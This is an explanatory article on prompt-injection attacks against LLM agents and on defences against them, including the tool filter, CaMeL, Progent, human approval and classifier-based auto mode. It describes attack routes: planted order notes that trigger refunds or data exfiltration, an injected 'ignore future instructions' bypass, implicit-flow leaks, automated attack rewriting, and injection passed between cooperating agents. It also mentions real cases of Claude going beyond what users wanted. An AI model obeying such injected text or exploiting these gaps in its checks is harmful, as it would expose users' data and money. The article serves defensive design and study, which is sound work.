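| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
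| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

A model that fails most of its user's tasks will often fail at the attacker's task as well, which may be why Command R+ looks safest. The wording of the attack also mattered a great deal. In a separate comparison on GPT-4o, the "important message" succeeded in 57.7% of cases, while "TODO" followed by the same goal succeeded in 3.7%. Addressing GPT-4o as Claude roughly halved the success rate.

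### The tool filter

Debenedetti and colleagues tried several defences on GPT-4o, and the tool filter worked best. Before the agent reads any data, the model gets the user's request and the list of tools, and names the tools the task needs. The application removes the others. If the user wants a summary of their emails, the agent keeps the tool for reading email but not the one for sending it. The agent then uses ordinary function calling with the shorter list.

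The filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, from 47.7% or 57.7% depending on which of the paper's undefended runs is the baseline. The agent also solved slightly more of its tasks under attack, 56.3% with the filter compared with 50.0% without it. Repeating the user's request after every tool result left the attack success rate at 27.8%, and an attacker could get around that defence by injecting an instruction to ignore future instructions.

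The filter does well because many of the user tasks only require reading, while the attacks require sending or changing something. In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack, so the filter doesn't protect against it. The refund for the broken kettle is such a case. The support agent needs `get_order` and `issue_refund`, so the filter would remove `send_email`, which would prevent the note on order 4417 from getting other people's orders emailed to a stranger. But it wouldn't stop the €900 refund, which needs only `issue_refund`.

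The filter also fails when the tools can't be listed in advance because the result of one call determines what to do next. It can fail, too, when an agent handles several tasks in one conversation, because an injected instruction can tell the model to wait until a later task makes the right tool available. AgentDojo didn't test that attack.

### Newer models and stronger attacks

These figures are all from 2024, and models have become much harder to fool with the same texts. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinating agent and ran 949 attack cases. With no added defence, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases on GPT-4.1, 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5.

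A model that scores zero on a fixed set of attacks can still be vulnerable to others. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5.5, did much worse in a July 2026 test by Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 19.0% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without permission checks, compared with an average of 0.09% for Anthropic's latest models at the time. Anthropic paid for the test, although the attacks had been tuned on one of its older models, Claude Opus 4.7.

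Even 0.09% is a risk if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose somebody leaves notes on 1,000 orders and each has an independent 0.09% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-0.0009)^{1000}\approx 0.59$$

*AutoDojo* (2026) automates this kind of persistence. It rewrites injections to target a particular agent and defence, using only whether each attempt succeeded as feedback. Many defences that had looked strong against fixed injections stopped fewer of these attacks. The defences worked best when the user's request specified exactly what the agent should do.

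### How CaMeL runs a payment

CaMeL builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a planning model receives the user's request and can arrange tool calls but never sees outside text, which a separate reading model processes without access to tools. In CaMeL, the planning model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it.

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to pay the invoice in today's email from the courier. An attacker has broken into the courier's mailbox, changed the account number on the invoice and added an instruction to forward the shop's customer list. With simplified names, CaMeL would proceed like this:

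1. The planning model reads the owner's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the program below.
2. The interpreter runs `find_email` and stores the email in a variable. The planning model doesn't see it.
3. The reading model extracts an amount of €480 and the attacker's account number. It may also be taken in by the instruction about the customer list, but it has no tool for forwarding anything.
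4. The interpreter attaches a tag to both values, recording that they came from the email.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, which the developer has written as an ordinary Python function.
6. The policy denies the payment because the account number came from an email.

```python
# Written by the planning model
email = find_email(sender="billing@courier.example", date="today")
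invoice = ask_reader("Extract the amount and the account number.", email)
send_payment(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)

# Written by the developer
def payment_policy(call, sources):
    trusted = {"owner", "supplier_register"}
    return "allow" if sources["account"] <= trusted else "deny"
```

The last line of the policy allows the payment only if every source of the account number is on the trusted list.

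Dividing the work between two models is enough to protect the customer list, because the program has no step that forwards it. But it doesn't protect the payment, because the plan always included a payment and the attacker changed only the account number. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL adds the tags and policies to close this gap. The tags also record who may read a value, so another policy could block an email that would send private data to someone not allowed to see it.

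A better plan would take the courier's account number from the shop's register of suppliers. The policy would then allow the payment, and the attacker could influence only the amount. The attacker could still raise €480 to €4,800 unless a policy compared the amount with what the shop had ordered. The policy also blocks payments to an honest courier that has changed banks, so somebody at the shop would have to phone the courier and update the register.

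### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL in each of their agents without any policies, because the results would otherwise have depended on which policies they chose. Their figures therefore show the effect of fixing the plan. Without a policy, the payment in the example would have gone to the attacker.

Averaged over five models, attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. But CaMeL also lowered the share of completed tasks on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, by 21.6 points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

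CaMeL made GPT-5.5 less useful without any measured gain in security, because none of the benchmark's attacks had worked on the model even without CaMeL. The reason to use CaMeL with such a model is to protect against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. A newly worded attack may fool the model, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without reading the attack.

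CaMeL also uses tokens differently from an ordinary agent. An ordinary agent can infer the format of a tool's result from the result itself, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code for results it never receives. The developer must therefore describe each tool's output in its definition, which makes the prompt longer. Each piece of text that needs interpreting also takes a separate call to the reading model. However, the planning model doesn't have to reprocess a conversation that grows with every tool result.

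### What gets past the interpreter

An attacker can still make the model that reads untrusted text return false information. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, text in one hotel's listing can get that hotel recommended without any tool call looking unusual.

Outside text can also decide which part of the program runs. Suppose a shop's planning model writes a program that refunds a customer if the courier reports the parcel as lost and otherwise sends an apology. Anyone who can alter the courier's report can trigger the refund. CaMeL treats this as normal behaviour because the refund was part of the plan.

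The tags have gaps as well. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the interpreter can miss a dependency when a program skips a branch:

```python
account = main_account
if "urgent" in email:
    account = reserve_account
```

If the email doesn't contain the word, the interpreter never marks `account` as depending on the email, although the email determined its value. Each such leak reveals only a yes or a no. CaMeL also leaks information by retrying failed programs, because whether a policy blocked an attempt can be revealing, and repeated attempts reveal more.

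A larger gap appears when CaMeL agents work together. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent had to send a colleague a summary of job applications on Slack. It got the data from a database agent and put the summary in its request to a notification agent. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. This instruction did not change the coordinating agent's plan or the database agent's plan. But the notification agent's planning model treated the request as trusted, like one from a user, and added a step to its program to email the attacker.

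Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request one agent sends another into a message and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool result, so that data must go in the variables, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded, and the agents' task completion rate on AssetOpsBench was on average 3.2 points lower than with ordinary CaMeL.

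*CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL by verifying a plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. Ordinary CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a payment might go through before a policy blocks the step that records it.

### Simpler designs with the same aim

CaMeL needs a special interpreter, but simpler designs are enough for many applications. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In each, once the agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design limits the tasks its agent can do.

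| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from preset actions and never sees their results | The choice of action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of calls before it reads any results | Arguments, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
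| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside text only through placeholders | The values behind the placeholders |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | The search or call that the model made from the message |

The shop could use an action selector to handle the most common question, which is where a parcel is. The model would choose `show_order_status`, and the shop's code would display the order directly to the customer. The model would never read the note, so the note couldn't influence it. But the agent couldn't answer a follow-up question about the order, because it wouldn't have access to what the customer had seen.

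Map-reduce would suit the shop's weekly check of 300 delayed parcels. A separate model call could read each order's note and answer only whether the customer wants to cancel. A malicious note could produce a false yes for its own order but couldn't affect the other 299.

### When the next tool depends on what the agent reads

All of these designs have trouble with tasks that the agent can't understand until it has started. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL agents failed most often because the plan was written before the data was read. An ordinary agent can make an extra lookup when it finds it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planning model thought of that case and wrote a branch for it. In some runs, an agent asked for data on a certain machine or period, received data on a similar one, and carried on because its program had no step to check for the difference.

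Planning ahead can cover many such cases. The shop knows that a complaint usually leads to a refund, an exchange or a question, and a program can include all three. Planning is much harder when the user lets the text decide what the agent should do. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Nobody can say which tools the agent will need until it opens the email. The agent is supposed to follow the instructions in this outside text, but malicious instructions can arrive the same way.

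Progent handles this by letting the permissions change during the task. Its policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes an update after each tool result. In the example, the updates go like this:

1. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email with the right subject.
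2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's own Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading email, looking up the account and posting to Slack.
3. The lookup shows that the account is called `alice`. The model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient.
4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule for sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

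The attacker might also fool the model that proposes the updates. Progent therefore has an SMT solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, compare the old and new policies. If $A(P_i)$ is the set of calls that policy $P_i$ allows, an update takes effect automatically when

$$A(P_{i+1})\subseteq A(P_i)$$

which means that it permits nothing new. An expansion needs approval. In the example, the rules in the second step would need it, and so would a rule for emailing the stranger.

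On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% without lowering the share of tasks the agent solved. In that test, Progent approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check. On the ASB benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

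Progent can't determine whether an expansion is justified, which is the hard part of the to-do example. It leaves that decision to a person or an automatic setting. Unlike CaMeL, it also doesn't check where an argument came from, so if a rule allowed payments to any account, Progent would accept the attacker's account number.

### People who approve almost everything

Many products ask a person to approve a call when the model makes it. The person can consider what the model has read, so this also works for tasks that nobody could plan in advance. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can set rules that allow a tool, block it or require approval each time. Claude Code checks the blocking rules first, so a broad permission can't override a specific ban.

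The weakness is approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

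The testers worked in an environment made for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose, so people may be more careful at work. Anthropic also used the result to promote an automatic alternative. But the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline within a session.

People pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections surely concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but the difference still favours designs that produce a plan before acting. The shop's owner could read CaMeL's three-line payment program and notice that the account number comes from the email, which a request to approve a €480 payment might not show.

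The shop should require an employee's approval only for unusual refunds, such as those above €100, because an employee who has to approve every €39 refund will soon approve them without checking. When approval is needed, the shop should show the employee the price, the customer's claim and any earlier refunds.

### Letting a model approve the calls

Anthropic's alternative is a classifier, a model that reviews each call and blocks the risky ones. In the study with the 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and allowed the other 116. Its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

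Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Text on a malicious web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a misled agent's explanations can't affect whether the classifier approves a call. If the agent tries to send passwords to an unknown website, the classifier can block the call without information about what prompted it.

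Because of this limited view, the classifier can't check whether an agent told to "cancel my job" looked up the job it names or invented it. In an early test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In these misses, it had usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

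Since 10 September 2026, developers have been able to use a similar check in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service. Anthropic's *Permission policies* lists three settings:

| Setting | What happens to a call |
|---|---|
| `always_allow` | It runs at once |
| `always_ask` | The session pauses until the developer's application approves or denies it |
| `auto` | Anthropic's server runs it, denies it or pauses for approval |

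With `auto`, the server evaluates each call using the tool, the arguments, the agent's earlier calls and the user's requests, so it can treat two calls to the same tool differently. If it rates a call as high-risk, it returns an error message to the agent, and the developer's application can't override the decision. It pauses for approval only when it can't reach a decision. Tools from MCP servers default to `always_ask`, so a tool later added to an MCP server needs approval before it runs, unless the developer has changed the setting.

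These settings cover only tools that run on the server side, such as built-in tools and those from MCP servers. `issue_refund` runs in the shop's own application, so `auto` would never review it.

The server infers what the user wants from messages that the application sends in the user's name, but not from instructions in tool results or web pages. If the shop forwards its customers' messages in this way, a customer's demand can cause the server to allow a call that it would otherwise have denied. Anthropic recommends `always_ask` for tools that a customer shouldn't be able to run without review.
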